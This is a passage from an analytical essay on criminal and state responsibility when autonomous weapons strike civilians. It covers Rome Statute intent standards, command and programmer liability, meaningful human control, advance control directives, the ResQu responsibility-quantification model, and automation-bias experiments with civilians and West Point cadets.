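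In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Bo argues that courts would better capture the wrong done by someone who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians if "intentionally" in article 8 included some forms of risk-taking. The text leaves some room for this, because article 30 applies "unless otherwise provided" and lawyers disagree about whether "intentionally" in article 8 sets its own standard.

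The meaning of this word matters a great deal because the Statute has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack. Gaeta quotes Bo's conclusion that judges face "an either/or situation". If the word covers at least the most serious risk-taking, the ICC can punish most kinds of indiscriminate attack as attacks on civilians. If it doesn't, most of them are not crimes under the Statute.

The ICC seems likely to take the stricter view. The Elements of Crimes require intent about both the attack and the civilian character of its target, although delegates argued over this during drafting. In the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, the court declined to base liability on foreseeing or accepting a risk, according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025). Article 22 of the Statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity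 in favour of the accused.

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a wider standard. It tried Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, for sniping and shelling that hit civilians in the city. In its 2003 judgment, the tribunal held that it was enough if the attacker "should have been aware" of a victim's civilian status. Gaeta interprets this as requiring recklessness, although the wording suggests negligence, and the tribunal ruled out negligence in later cases. In the ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I, "wilfully" likewise covers recklessness but not ordinary carelessness. A court in Bosnia and Herzegovina followed the wider approach in 2009, and other states can adopt it in their own laws.

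Commanders risk civilian lives in almost every attack near a town, and the law often permits them to. The wider standard of recklessness does not make all of these attacks criminal, because it covers only unjustified risks. To decide whether a risk was justified, a judge would have to ask much the same questions as in a moral assessment of the commander.

*Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* concludes that even the wider standard, dolus eventualis, would not be enough for a conviction in most situations where people and machines work together, because autonomy changes the cognitive environment in which people act. For example, a commander who trusts the software may never consider that its next target could be a civilian, and she cannot accept a risk she has not noticed. Bo's paper is about semi-autonomous weapons and AI that supports targeting decisions.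 Someone who launches a fully autonomous munition at an unknown set of targets may find it harder to claim that the risk never occurred to her.

### One strike and four states of mind

Suppose that the commander's munition destroys a bus on the road and kills four passengers. The physical events are the same in four versions of this invented case:

1. She wanted to kill the passengers, so she loaded a target profile that matched the bus.
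2. She wanted to destroy a tank that was due later. She knew that the profile matched the bus and that the bus would come first, so she was virtually certain that the munition would attack it.
3. She chose the four-hour mission although twelve minutes would have been enough, knowing that there was a 63% chance of a wrongful attack.
4. She believed the weapon was safe because she had not read a report on her desk, which warned that it often confused buses with armoured vehicles.

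The table shows the likely result if prosecutors charged her with attacking civilians and could prove her state of mind.

| Her state of mind | ICC, strict reading | ICC, if accepting a risk counts as intent | "Wilfully", as the Yugoslav tribunal read it | National law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted it | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Was virtually certain of it | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
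| Knew of a substantial risk | Not guilty | Guilty if she accepted the outcome | Guilty | Depends on the state |
| Should have known but did not | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty only in states that punish negligent war crimes |

The courts' choice of standard therefore matters most in the third version. This version is also the most typical of autonomous weapons, because a deployer usually wants to destroy military targets and knows that the weapon sometimes errs.

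Whether a wrongful attack is a risk or a virtual certainty also depends on the length of the mission. At the error rate and traffic in the road example, the munition would examine 925 civilian vehicles in 18.5 hours, and the chance of at least one wrongful attack would rise from 63% to 1 − 0.995^925, or about 99%. A commander who knows these figures is almost certain that some civilian vehicle will be hit, although she cannot tell which. Not knowing who the victim will be is no defence for someone who leaves a bomb in a railway station, so it should not automatically be a defence for her.

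Her liability depends on what counts as one attack. If a new attack begins whenever the munition selects a target, the chance of error for each civilian vehicle is 0.5%, and she is never virtually certain that any one attack will hit civilians. If the whole mission is one attack, she is virtually certain that it will hit civilians. But she could argue that she directed the attack at armoured vehicles and that the civilian deaths were incidental. Foreseeing incidental deaths is not a crime by itself, so a prosecutor relying on article 8's second crime would have to prove that she knew they would be clearly excessive.

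Prosecutors must also prove what the commander knew or intended, and limits on the weapon's use can supply evidence. Bo and colleagues explain that legal reviews of new weapons can inform the manuals written for their users. A commander may normally assume that the people who tested the weapon and wrote its manual acted in good faith. If she launches it over a town when the manual restricts it to open country, a court could infer that she knew or intended what followed. Gaeta adds that someone who keeps using a weapon after it has struck the wrong targets may have intended the next such strike. Without clear limits, a commander who wanted to hit the bus could more easily blame the software.

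### Failing to stop the weapon

An operator who did not launch the munition might still have been able to abort its attack. An Asser Institute article on Bo's work illustrates this problem with a weapon that is programmed to attack a tank but attacks a bus full of civilians instead. Article 57 requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended once it becomes apparent that it is unlawful, but it is disputed whether an operator who watches and does nothing commits a war crime.

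States drafting the Rome Statute rejected a general rule on omissions because they could not agree on its requirements. Additional Protocol I obliges states to repress grave breaches that result from a person's failure to act when they had a duty to do so. But lawyers disagree about whether customary law makes that person a perpetrator or only allows states to treat them as one.

The wording of a crime also affects whether an operator can be convicted for failing to act. According to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), liability for committing a crime by omission seems to apply only to crimes defined by a result. Letting a munition kill passengers meets that requirement under Additional Protocol I. The Rome Statute instead punishes directing an attack, which an idle operator arguably has not done. This makes it harder to convict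 an operator who only watches, although it also means that prosecutors don't have to prove causation against a deployer.

Bo argues for keeping people able to supervise and stop an attack, partly so that courts can apply liability for omissions as widely as possible. This reason for live supervision does not depend on prediction. It does not apply to a sensor-fuzed submunition, which cannot be stopped, so no one could be liable for failing to stop it.

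### When the subordinate is a machine

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders criminally responsible for certain crimes committed by forces under their effective control. The commander must have known, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes, and must have failed to take reasonable measures to prevent them or to report them for investigation and prosecution. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than article 30's intent and knowledge, so the doctrine appeals to people who want to close the gap shown in the table's last row.

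Command responsibility is hard to apply if the supposed subordinate is a weapon. The doctrine presupposes that someone else committed a crime, and a munition cannot form the intent that a war crime requires. A commander also cannot send a munition to be prosecuted, and the states in the CCW talks have agreed that accountability cannot pass to machines. If a human subordinate launched the munition by honest mistake, the commander still has no subordinate's crime to answer for, however careless the commander was. The doctrine applies normally only if that subordinate committed a crime, for example by deliberately using the weapon against civilians.

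Some lawyers reply that a commander's relationship with an AWS is similar enough to the one with soldiers for the doctrine to apply. In both cases the commander assigns a task to something that acts with some independence, and has a duty to keep it in check. In *Autonomous cyber weapons and command responsibility*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) say that effective control over such a weapon might involve monitoring it constantly in real time and being able to adjust its algorithm or abort the operation if the weapon behaved unexpectedly. On this view, the duty to acquire knowledge would include keeping up with the technology. A commander who knew that a software update would make the weapon more accurate and didn't install it could be negligent.

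This reply identifies sensible duties, but it does not explain how a weapon commits the underlying crime. To fill that gap, judges would have to accept something like Hallevy's theory that machines can offend, or legislators would have to create a new offence of failing to control a weapon. The reply also helps least when a commander has lost contact with a munition, because the commander then lacks the real-time control that Buchan and Tsagourias describe. It would be most useful in that case, since a commander who can adjust and abort a munition's attacks can already prevent many wrongful strikes.

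On Gaeta's account, a deployer who personally launches the weapon performs the attack herself, so she can be responsible without having a subordinate. Prosecutors then have to prove a stricter state of mind than article 28 requires, which is why the dispute over that article continues.

### Could a programmer commit a war crime?

Programmers decide much of what a weapon will attack, often years before anyone launches it. *Are Programmers in or 'out of' Control?* (Bo, 2022) argues that programmers who could foresee the risk of a crime being committed with the technology may be criminally responsible. In Gaeta's summary, Bo reasons that they keep significant control even while other people use the weapon, because they partly decide how it will comply with IHL and react to its surroundings.

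The time between programming a weapon and its use in war is a serious obstacle to convicting a programmer. For a war crime, the accused's conduct must take place in the context of an armed conflict and be associated with it. Gaeta points out that programmers usually work in peacetime and without any link to a particular war, so she thinks that in principle they cannot be responsible for war crimes when the weapon later fails. For example, it would be hard to connect an engineer who carelessly trained a vehicle classifier to a war that broke out three years later.

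The link is easier to establish if the work continues during the war. Suppose an army sends the engineer a list of vehicles that its munitions failed to attack, and he widens the target profile overnight. Bo and colleagues consider such updates conceivable. They add that a developer might have enough control over a weapon's capabilities to connect their work causally to a war crime. If the engineer joins the unit and sets the parameters for each mission, it is hard to say whether he is a developer or a user.

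Assistance is the mode of responsibility that best fits programmers, because a person can assist a crime from far away and long beforehand. Under the Rome Statute, however, they must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. An engineer who knows that an army will use his software to attack civilians, but only wants to keep his job, may not meet this condition, although lawyers dispute what "purpose" adds to knowledge. A wider standard requires only that he knew his work would assist a war crime, but even that is hard to prove when teams write parts of the software at different times and for different purposes. The prosecutor must also show that his contribution had a substantial effect on the crime.

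Assistance also requires a crime to assist. If the commander honestly believes that the munition will attack only tanks, a careless programmer cannot be an accomplice to an intentional attack on civilians. But a programmer who secretly makes the software attack buses during a war could be convicted even if the commander is innocent, because Article 25 covers people who commit a crime through another person, whether or not that other person is criminally responsible.

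Gaeta suggests another possible basis for liability, the duty to review new weapons under article 36 of Additional Protocol I. If this duty also bound the individuals who develop or approve a weapon, they might be criminally liable for a serious failure to check its legality. This would deal with the problem of distance in time better than the law on assistance does, because the duty applies during development. But she says lawyers still have to explore this idea, and article 36 mentions only states.

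### State responsibility and military discipline

A state can be responsible even if no individual has committed a crime. International law holds states responsible for their internationally wrongful acts, and Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) restates this for acts that involve artificial intelligence. Under article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do and must, if the case demands, pay compensation for violations. A state can also be responsible for failing to review a weapon properly, and perhaps for supplying a weapon to another state it knew would misuse it.

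The legal scholar Bérénice Boutin argues that the state's link to an attack becomes too weak if nobody can intervene after activation. She accepts the link for weapons that an operator can override, because political and military leaders authorised their use and set their parameters. Gaeta replies that leaders make the same decisions about a weapon that nobody can override, so it should be treated the same way. In her view, the state is responsible because members of its armed forces used the weapon while performing their functions, and nobody has to prove that their conduct caused the violation. If the machine's independence broke this link, a state could escape responsibility by choosing a weapon that its own soldiers could not explain.

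Honest mistakes are more open to dispute. Abhimanyu Jain argues that a state does not violate the ban on attacking civilians if a strike results from an honest and reasonable mistake. In *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue that includes Jain's work, Gaeta and Bo lean towards the opposite view because the ban contains no exception for mistakes. On their reading, the state would have violated the law in all four versions of the bus case, and no court would need to know what the commander was thinking. The victims might then receive compensation.

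A commander who left the report unread can face military discipline. In some countries, negligence such as failing to seek precise information about a target can be an administrative offence or lead to disciplinary measures. Elsewhere, as in the United States, ordinary laws on negligent killing might apply. Bo and colleagues warn that negligence is also hard to prove, because opaque software and excessive trust in automation may keep users from noticing a risk. Digital logs could help investigators reconstruct what the weapon detected and what its user did. But armed forces usually investigate themselves, and states choose their own methods and standards of evidence and rarely disclose them in detail.

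## How do understanding and attention connect a person to the outcome?

A fair judgement of a commander who launches a munition depends on whether she understood the weapon and thought about the decision. A digital log can't show either, though it can show when she launched the munition and what limits she set. Some accounts of human control list what she must know and decide before the attack, some also set conditions for the weapon, and others call for a person to keep watching while it runs.

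### Knowledge and causation in one person

In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Kwik divides accountability into a mental component and a causal one. He argues that a deployer can have both, contrary to people who warn of a responsibility gap. They claim that nobody has both, because the programmer is too far removed from the decision to attack and the commander did not foresee the malfunction. Kwik traces how each step in planning an attack contributes to one component or the other.

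The deployer begins by learning about the weapon, the place and how each will affect the other. In the road example, suppose the commander reads that the munition's software sometimes confuses buses with armoured vehicles in dust. Her staff tell her that a bus passes every half hour and that the road is dry. She concludes that traffic will raise dust and the munition will make more mistakes than usual. Kwik compares such knowledge to an artillery officer's understanding of how wind affects a shell. This knowledge also includes how the enemy might interfere with the weapon, because an attacker's precautions must take account of foreseeable countermeasures that could endanger civilians.

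She can predict the likely effects from what she knows and the limits she sets. In Kwik's account, her knowledge and prediction supply the mental component, because she cannot then claim that she could not have known. Her choice of weapon and her limits supply the causal component. She could have used a guided missile or kept the mission short. If she instead sends the munition over the road for four hours and it destroys a bus, the attack results from those choices, even though software selected the bus.

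Kwik adds a stage that his sources rarely mention, in which the deployer finds out what the weapon struck and uses that information to plan the next attack. This removes another excuse, because a commander who learned yesterday that the munition had hit a bus can't call the same error unforeseeable today.

Kwik concludes that accountability "follows naturally" if the deployer has properly carried out all the earlier steps. This is convincing for a deployer who knowingly accepted a danger without good reason, but much less so for a careful one. Suppose a commander took every reasonable precaution, and the munition still struck a bus because of a flaw that no reasonable test would have revealed. She carried out every step, so accountability should follow. But she doesn't fit Kwik's explanation of the causal component, which describes a deployer who makes "a reckless decision" or leaves out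 limits that a reasonable officer would have set.

The difficulty comes from treating causing a violation as the same thing as being at fault for it. The careful commander caused the strike in the ordinary sense, because it would not have happened if she had left the munition on the ground. But she was not at fault, and the more closely a deployer follows Kwik's steps, the less likely fault becomes. She is still accountable in the sense that she has to explain her decision and an inquiry could in principle have ended in a sanction, but it would be wrong to expect the inquiry to find someone to punish. Beck and Barlag, in *Humanity in War*, ask how individual criminal accountability can stay fair as armed forces use more autonomous weapons, and a rule that convicted this commander would be unfair.

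A careless deployer creates the opposite problem. If the commander left the warning about buses unread, she lacks the knowledge that is supposed to supply the mental component. She is to blame for her ignorance, but most war crimes require a worse state of mind than carelessness. Kwik's steps set out what she should have done, but they can't ensure that she does it. His framework refutes the claim that no single person can have both the knowledge and the causal role, but it doesn't show that someone always will.

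### Responding to reasons

Marauhn (2019), in *The Notion of Meaningful Human Control*, uses only the two elements that Kwik quotes: cognition, or knowing the consequences, and volition, or an intent that stays with people. These resemble the knowledge and intent that criminal courts look for. Deploying a weapon is enough for volition, so a commander's intent does not lapse when she stops watching the munition. But her intent at launch is general. For example, she may intend to destroy armoured vehicles on a road without having formed an intention about any particular vehicle.

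Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems*, start from the philosophical debate about free will, and in particular from an idea called "guidance control". Roughly, people guide an action if it comes from their own way of deciding and they would have acted differently given a good enough reason. A driver on the way to work guides the car in this sense, because she would brake for a child. A driver having a seizure does not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt the idea into two conditions, both of which an autonomous system must meet to be under meaningful human control:

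- *Tracking*: the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- *Tracing*: the system's design makes it possible to trace any outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

Tracing an outcome to a person is not enough if that person had no idea what the weapon would do. In a passage that Kwik quotes, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that commanders need a sound understanding of a weapon's function, capabilities and limitations.

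An armoured ambulance shows how the conditions differ. Suppose one drives along the commander's road during the twelve minutes. The munition destroys it because it has the same body as the enemy's armoured vehicles. The law protects ambulances, and this one carries a red cross, but the munition's sensors measure only shape and heat. The commander knew this from her training. She launched because nobody had reported ambulances in the area.

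| Condition | What it requires here | Did the case meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition | She knew the consequences of launching | Partly. She knew that the munition would attack an armoured ambulance if one came, but not that one would come |
| Volition | The attack carried out her intent | Yes for the attack on armoured vehicles in general, but she did not intend to hit an ambulance |
| Tracking | The munition could respond to her reason for sparing ambulances | No. It would have attacked with or without the red cross |
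| Tracing | The strike leads back to someone who understood the weapon | Yes, to her |

Now suppose the munition has a camera, recognises the red cross and leaves the ambulance alone. It does better on tracking. But however well it behaves, it fails on tracing if it reached the unit that morning, nobody there has trained with it, and its makers can't explain how its learned model works.

Marauhn's elements both concern the person, so better training could satisfy them without any change to the munition. Tracking also requires the weapon to respond to the person's reasons. This requirement explains what was wrong with the strike on the ambulance. A well-informed commander had ordered the mission, but her good reason not to hit ambulances made no difference to what the munition did.

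If a commander wants to kill the passengers on a bus and loads a target profile that matches the bus, her weapon responds perfectly to her wishes. It presumably still fails the condition, because the word "moral" limits the relevant reasons to those she ought to act on. People have to agree on what those reasons are before engineers can design a weapon to respond to them, and reasonable officers may disagree about how much risk to an ambulance the destruction of a tank can justify.

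Controlling the context in which a crude weapon is used can help it meet the tracking condition. If no ambulance can reach the area, the munition's inability to recognize red crosses has no effect there, and the weapon arguably responds to everything that matters in that place. To this extent, tracking requires the same limits as predictability. The two requirements differ for Devitt's missile, which could change course to save a child and so responds to its user's reasons but is harder to predict.

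Tracing requires that someone understand the weapon but does not specify who or when, so that person could be an engineer. This guarantees that there is somebody to question after a bad strike. However, an engineer who trained a classifier three years earlier never saw the site of the strike, and war crimes law can rarely reach people who did their work in peacetime.

### Before the attack or during it?

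Some of the thinking has to happen at the design stage, because a deployer can set only the limits that the design allows. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) summarises Australia's account of its control over weapons as a series of stages. The stages begin with legal and policy guidance for designers, continue through testing and review, training and strategic direction, and end with the decisions to deploy a force and to employ its weapons. Control of this sort can filter out bad weapons, but it can't replace a judgement about a particular attack.

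The Dutch government placed the essential judgement at the planning stage, when a commander knows the mission. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, accept that this may work for deliberate targeting, in which planners already know that a target exists and where it is. They think it fails for dynamic targeting, in which a weapon pursues targets that turn up during the mission. A state keeps its duty of care towards civilians for as long as the weapon flies, but it has no means of performing that duty if its soldiers can't influence the weapon after launch.

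The most demanding view requires someone to be thinking while the attack takes place. This depends on a live link, which Kwik calls linked control. It is the only element of human control that some of his sources actively opposed. Some sources called it essential, others denied that the law strictly requires it, and Article 36 left the question open.

In the ambulance case, someone supervising the attack live through a camera might have seen the red cross. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that machine learning can produce bizarre mistakes that a person would easily notice and avoid. Their argument applies even where there are no civilians, since an enemy soldier may surrender or be too badly hurt to fight. Their example is the SGR-A1, a robot sentry on the South Korean side of the demilitarised zone, and they say a person should at least have to approve each attack by such a system. Supervision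 also solves a problem with Marauhn's idea of volition. The commander's intent covered only a type of vehicle, but a supervisor who looks at a particular vehicle and lets the attack continue has made a decision about that vehicle.

If operators had to be able to recall every autonomous weapon, an enemy might jam the communication link or use it to take over the weapon. It would also be odd to forbid a munition in empty desert only because nobody can recall it, when armies lawfully fire artillery shells that nobody can recall either. Supporters of planning-stage control can reply that limits set beforehand, known as procedural control, are good enough in such places.

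A supervisor can also watch a weapon without understanding it. Kwik lists three reasons writers give for doubting that a supervisor is really in control: the supervisor may not know how the system works, may trust it too much, or may know too little about the surroundings to tell when to step in. In each case the supervisor could intervene, but the attack goes ahead as it would have without them. Supporters of live supervision mostly agree that it requires adequate information and time, so this is an objection to bad supervision more than to their position. Experiments are needed to find out how often supervision is bad in practice.

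People may want a person involved for reasons that have little to do with control. *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on an ICRC blog, mentions the dignity of those under attack and the worry that wars will become politically easier to start. It suggests that if these concerns are persuasive, states could require a minimum of human involvement for its own sake, without confusing it with control. This separation is useful because someone who wants a human to consider each death should not have to claim that a supervisor would prevent mistakes, and should not lose the argument if tests show that the supervisor prevents none.

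The case for live supervision is strongest when a person has information the weapon lacks and enough time to use it. That was true of the ambulance on the road, but it is rarely true of a shell a few seconds from a base. A rule could require supervision wherever a person could realistically notice and stop a wrongful strike. Such a rule would be harder to write and enforce than a single rule for all weapons, because it would depend on evidence about each kind of mission.

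### Advance control directives

Devitt describes three situations in which nobody can follow a weapon closely as it acts. In a large swarm, too much happens at once. An automatic defence against a cyberattack acts faster than anyone can think. When an underwater vehicle crosses an ocean at a few knots, almost nothing happens for weeks and its supervisor's mind wanders. Training can speed up a soldier's reflexes, but Devitt argues that it can't speed up deliberate reasoning.

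She therefore proposes that commanders think through a mission before it begins, by rehearsing it in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. Software would slow down the cyber defence, speed up the underwater voyage, and break the swarm's behaviour into parts that a person can grasp. The commander would then sign an *advance control directive*, which authorises what the system may do while nobody can intervene.

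According to Devitt, such a directive could describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather in which it may operate, and the missions it may carry out. It would state the commander's goals and attitude to risk, separate functions the manufacturer is responsible for from behaviour the commander has authorised, and specify what the system must record. For the munition on the road, a directive might permit two attacks on tracked vehicles within twelve minutes, forbid any attack in thick dust, and require a record of every vehicle the sensors examined.

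Devitt models a commander's authorisation of an autonomous weapon on the advance care directive, which lets patients refuse treatments such as tube feeding before they become too ill to decide. In both cases, people make a decision with grave consequences for a time when they won't be able to intervene. A patient's directive carries more legal weight after sustained discussion with doctors than after a single conversation, and misleading information can undermine it. Likewise, Devitt holds that a commander who received only the facts that suited somebody's agenda did not freely authorise what followed. Devitt also requires the commander to be free from coercion, able to reason about probabilities, and able to imagine complicated situations that have not happened.

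Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives often have no link to the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and in ways nobody discussed. War is at least as changeable, and Devitt mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan in phases nearly led to disaster for the British.

Devitt replies that a machine's functions can be restricted, and that it won't change its mind about the agreement or deviate from what its commander authorised. This is reasonable for a simple weapon with firm limits on area and time, but doubtful for one that uses machine learning, since a model that mistakes a bus for a tracked vehicle will break the directive without any sign. She acknowledges elsewhere in the chapter that the predictability of such systems is an open question.

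Another difference between the hospital and the battlefield is that patients accept risks to themselves, while a commander accepts risks for other people, who have not agreed to them. Devitt responds to part of this objection by arguing that commanders risk moral injury, the lasting distress of having been responsible for something terrible, and that they may also bear legal responsibility. That may give a commander reason to take the directive seriously, but it doesn't provide the consent that makes a patient's directive legitimate. The authority of the commander's directive therefore has to come from the law on attacks.

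Even so, the proposal could improve the evidence of what a commander knew. If the directive discusses buses in dust, she can't later claim that the danger never occurred to her, and investigators can see why she accepted it. If it omits ambulances, they can ask whether a competent team should have thought of them. The document doesn't prove that she considered these risks herself, because her staff could write it and she could sign it unread. Devitt warns about serious decisions turning into box-ticking. A record of the simulations she ran, including the ones that went wrong, would be better evidence than her signature.

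Directives also become outdated. One that a commander signs an hour before launch may describe the road accurately, but one kept on file for a year describes only roads of that kind. Devitt expects armed forces to build and update a library of these documents. This would save a great deal of work, but it would also make it easy to reuse last month's reasoning without checking whether it still applies.

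### Measuring a person's share

When a person and a machine decide together, it is hard to tell how much the person contributed. Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a way to measure this in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, using autonomous weapons as their main example. They measure causal responsibility, the extent to which an outcome depended on what a person did, and don't claim to measure blame.

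The model uses entropy, which in information theory is the amount of uncertainty about something. For a variable *X* that takes each value *x* with probability *p*(*x*), it is

*H*(*X*) = −∑ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. Conditional entropy, written *H*(*Z* | *Y*), is the uncertainty that remains about *Z* on average once we know *Y*. Douer and Meyer define a person's share of responsibility for an action *Z* as

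Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*₁ … *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ are the machine's measurements, *Y*ₐ is its analysis of them, and *Y*ₛ is the action it selects. The share is therefore the fraction of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know everything the machine did. The model attributes all of this remaining uncertainty to the person.

The formula becomes simpler for a weapon that classifies objects while an operator has the final word on each attack. If *Y* is the weapon's classification and *X* is the operator's choice, then *X* determines the outcome, and

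Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*)

Take a weapon that recommends attacking half of the objects it examines and sparing the other half. An operator who always follows it adds nothing that we could not have predicted from the recommendation, so her share is 0. Now suppose that she departs from 10% of its recommendations, equally often in each direction. She still attacks half of the objects, so *H*(*X*) is 1 bit. The uncertainty that remains once we know the recommendation is

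−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47

The same calculation gives her share for other rates of departure.

| How often she departs from the recommendation | Her share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1% of the time | 0.08 |
| 10% of the time | 0.47 |
| 50% of the time | 1 |
| Always | 0 |

The formula gives strange results in the last two rows. An operator who ignores the screen and flips a coin departs from the weapon's recommendations half of the time, and the formula assigns her full responsibility. An operator who always does the opposite of what the weapon recommends gets 0, although she attacks every target it recommends against attacking. She gets 0 because the formula measures only how unpredictable her actions are given the recommendations, and they are perfectly predictable.

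For the same reason, the share doesn't distinguish reasoned departures from random ones. One operator might overrule the weapon 10% of the time because her own camera shows that it has made a mistake. Another might overrule it whenever a ten-sided die lands on 1. If both depart equally often in each direction, both have a share of 0.47. A third operator might study every object carefully, find the weapon right each time, and approve all its recommendations. Her share is 0, the same as for someone who approves everything without looking.

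The third operator would have stopped a wrongful attack if the weapon had recommended one, and many people would say that this makes her responsible for the attacks she approved. Douer and Meyer discuss an older measure of responsibility that captures this idea. It gives a person a score of 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly in what others do, that would make that person's action decisive. An operator with the final word is already decisive, so *N* is 0 and she always scores 1. They reject this measure for designing systems because it describes one known event and leaves out probability. But it helps show that an operator can have full power to change an outcome while having no average influence on outcomes.

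When Douer and Meyer apply their model to weapons, they exclude the coin-flipper by assuming a rational operator who knows how good the weapon is and combines its recommendation with her own information as well as anyone could. Under these assumptions, her share depends mostly on how her ability to distinguish targets from other objects compares with the weapon's. If the weapon is more than twice as good at this, her share falls below 20%, and if it is more than three times as good, her share is close to 0. Her share rises again if, for example, she cares much more than the designers did about sparing civilians, because she then has a reason to overrule even a very accurate weapon.

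In this model, whether the weapon waits for the operator's approval or attacks unless she stops it makes no difference, because she has the same information either way. Douer and Meyer conclude that merely demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They acknowledge that the result depends on ignoring time. An operator with two seconds to abort an attack is plainly worse off than one whose approval the weapon must wait for. The result is still a good reason to ask what an operator can see that the weapon can't before debating whether she should approve attacks or veto them.

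In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the model on people who worked with classification systems of different quality. They report that it predicted both what people did and how responsible they felt. They also infer that a person working with a far more capable system has only a small share of the responsibility, even if their formal role seems important.

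The original measure averages over many decisions, and it assumes that neither the person nor the machine changes in the meantime. It can't be used on a single bad strike, which is usually what an inquiry has to examine. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, add two measures for that purpose. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person. The other, which they call reasonability, compares the expected value of what the person chose with that of the best choice available:

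Reasonability = *e*^*U*(chosen) / *e*^*U*(best)

*U* is the expected value of an action, given everything the person knew at the time. The best action scores 1, and a much worse one scores close to 0.

In their example, 20% of the items a system examines are signals. When the system reports a signal, the probability that it is real is 72% on that evidence alone. Based only on the user's own observation, the probability is 1%. A rational user who combines the two arrives at 8% and rejects the report, but the signal was real. By the new measures, 79% of the information behind her decision was her own, and her reasonability is 1 because rejecting the report was the right decision given what she knew. If the signals were enemy tanks, an inquiry could conclude that she did nothing wrong in letting one escape.

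Reasonability separates a good departure from a foolish one, which the original formula could not do. It still does not show whether the operator thought about her decision, because it only compares her action with the evidence. An operator who rolls a die and happens to overrule the weapon when the evidence supports doing so also scores 1. To find out whether she weighed the evidence, investigators would have to look at other things, such as how long she spent on the decision, which images she opened and what she said to her colleagues.

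None of these measures directly covers a deployer who launches a weapon that nobody supervises. They take the weapon's settings as given and apply only once it is examining objects. A commander who cuts a mission from four hours to twelve minutes prevents many wrongful attacks without overruling any recommendation. An operator's share near 0 therefore doesn't excuse the commander above her, who chose the weapon and the mission and had the most time to think about both.

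## Do people who supervise or approve attacks in fact decide?

Experiments can show whether an operator checks every recommended attack or approves them all without looking, because researchers can deliberately include wrong recommendations and see whether the operator notices.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough, and *algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject the advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, such as approving a strike on a bus because the screen labels it a tank, and to errors of omission, such as letting a strike go ahead because no alarm sounded. Operators who approve each attack mainly risk errors of commission, while those who supervise a weapon that attacks unless stopped mainly risk errors of omission. The targeting experiments below test what people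 do with advice they receive, so they are better evidence about approval than about supervision.

### Advice about targets

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested.

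Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Those in the middle of the range of AI background were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice, with an estimated probability of 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most.

These findings come from a 2022 survey. The advice was often right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to want help.

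In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft. Cadets had an estimated 8% probability of following wrong AI advice, compared with 18% for the civilians, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but this description made almost no difference to the civilians.

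Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the gap, but acknowledge their design cannot prove it. The cadets volunteered, took the survey three years later than the comparison group, and were much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52%. Background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice in the adjusted comparison, so lessons about AI may not be the main reason. The cadets were students answering a survey, not officers in combat.

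The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the rounds analysed, but this figure is doubtful and may overstate their distrust. According to the paper, it counts only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, yet the number of rounds is close to the total for all easier rounds with AI advice. If the count does include them all, many of these "rejections" came from people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The finding about cadets would still hold, because they were probably right more often to begin with and so had more chances to be misled by wrong advice.

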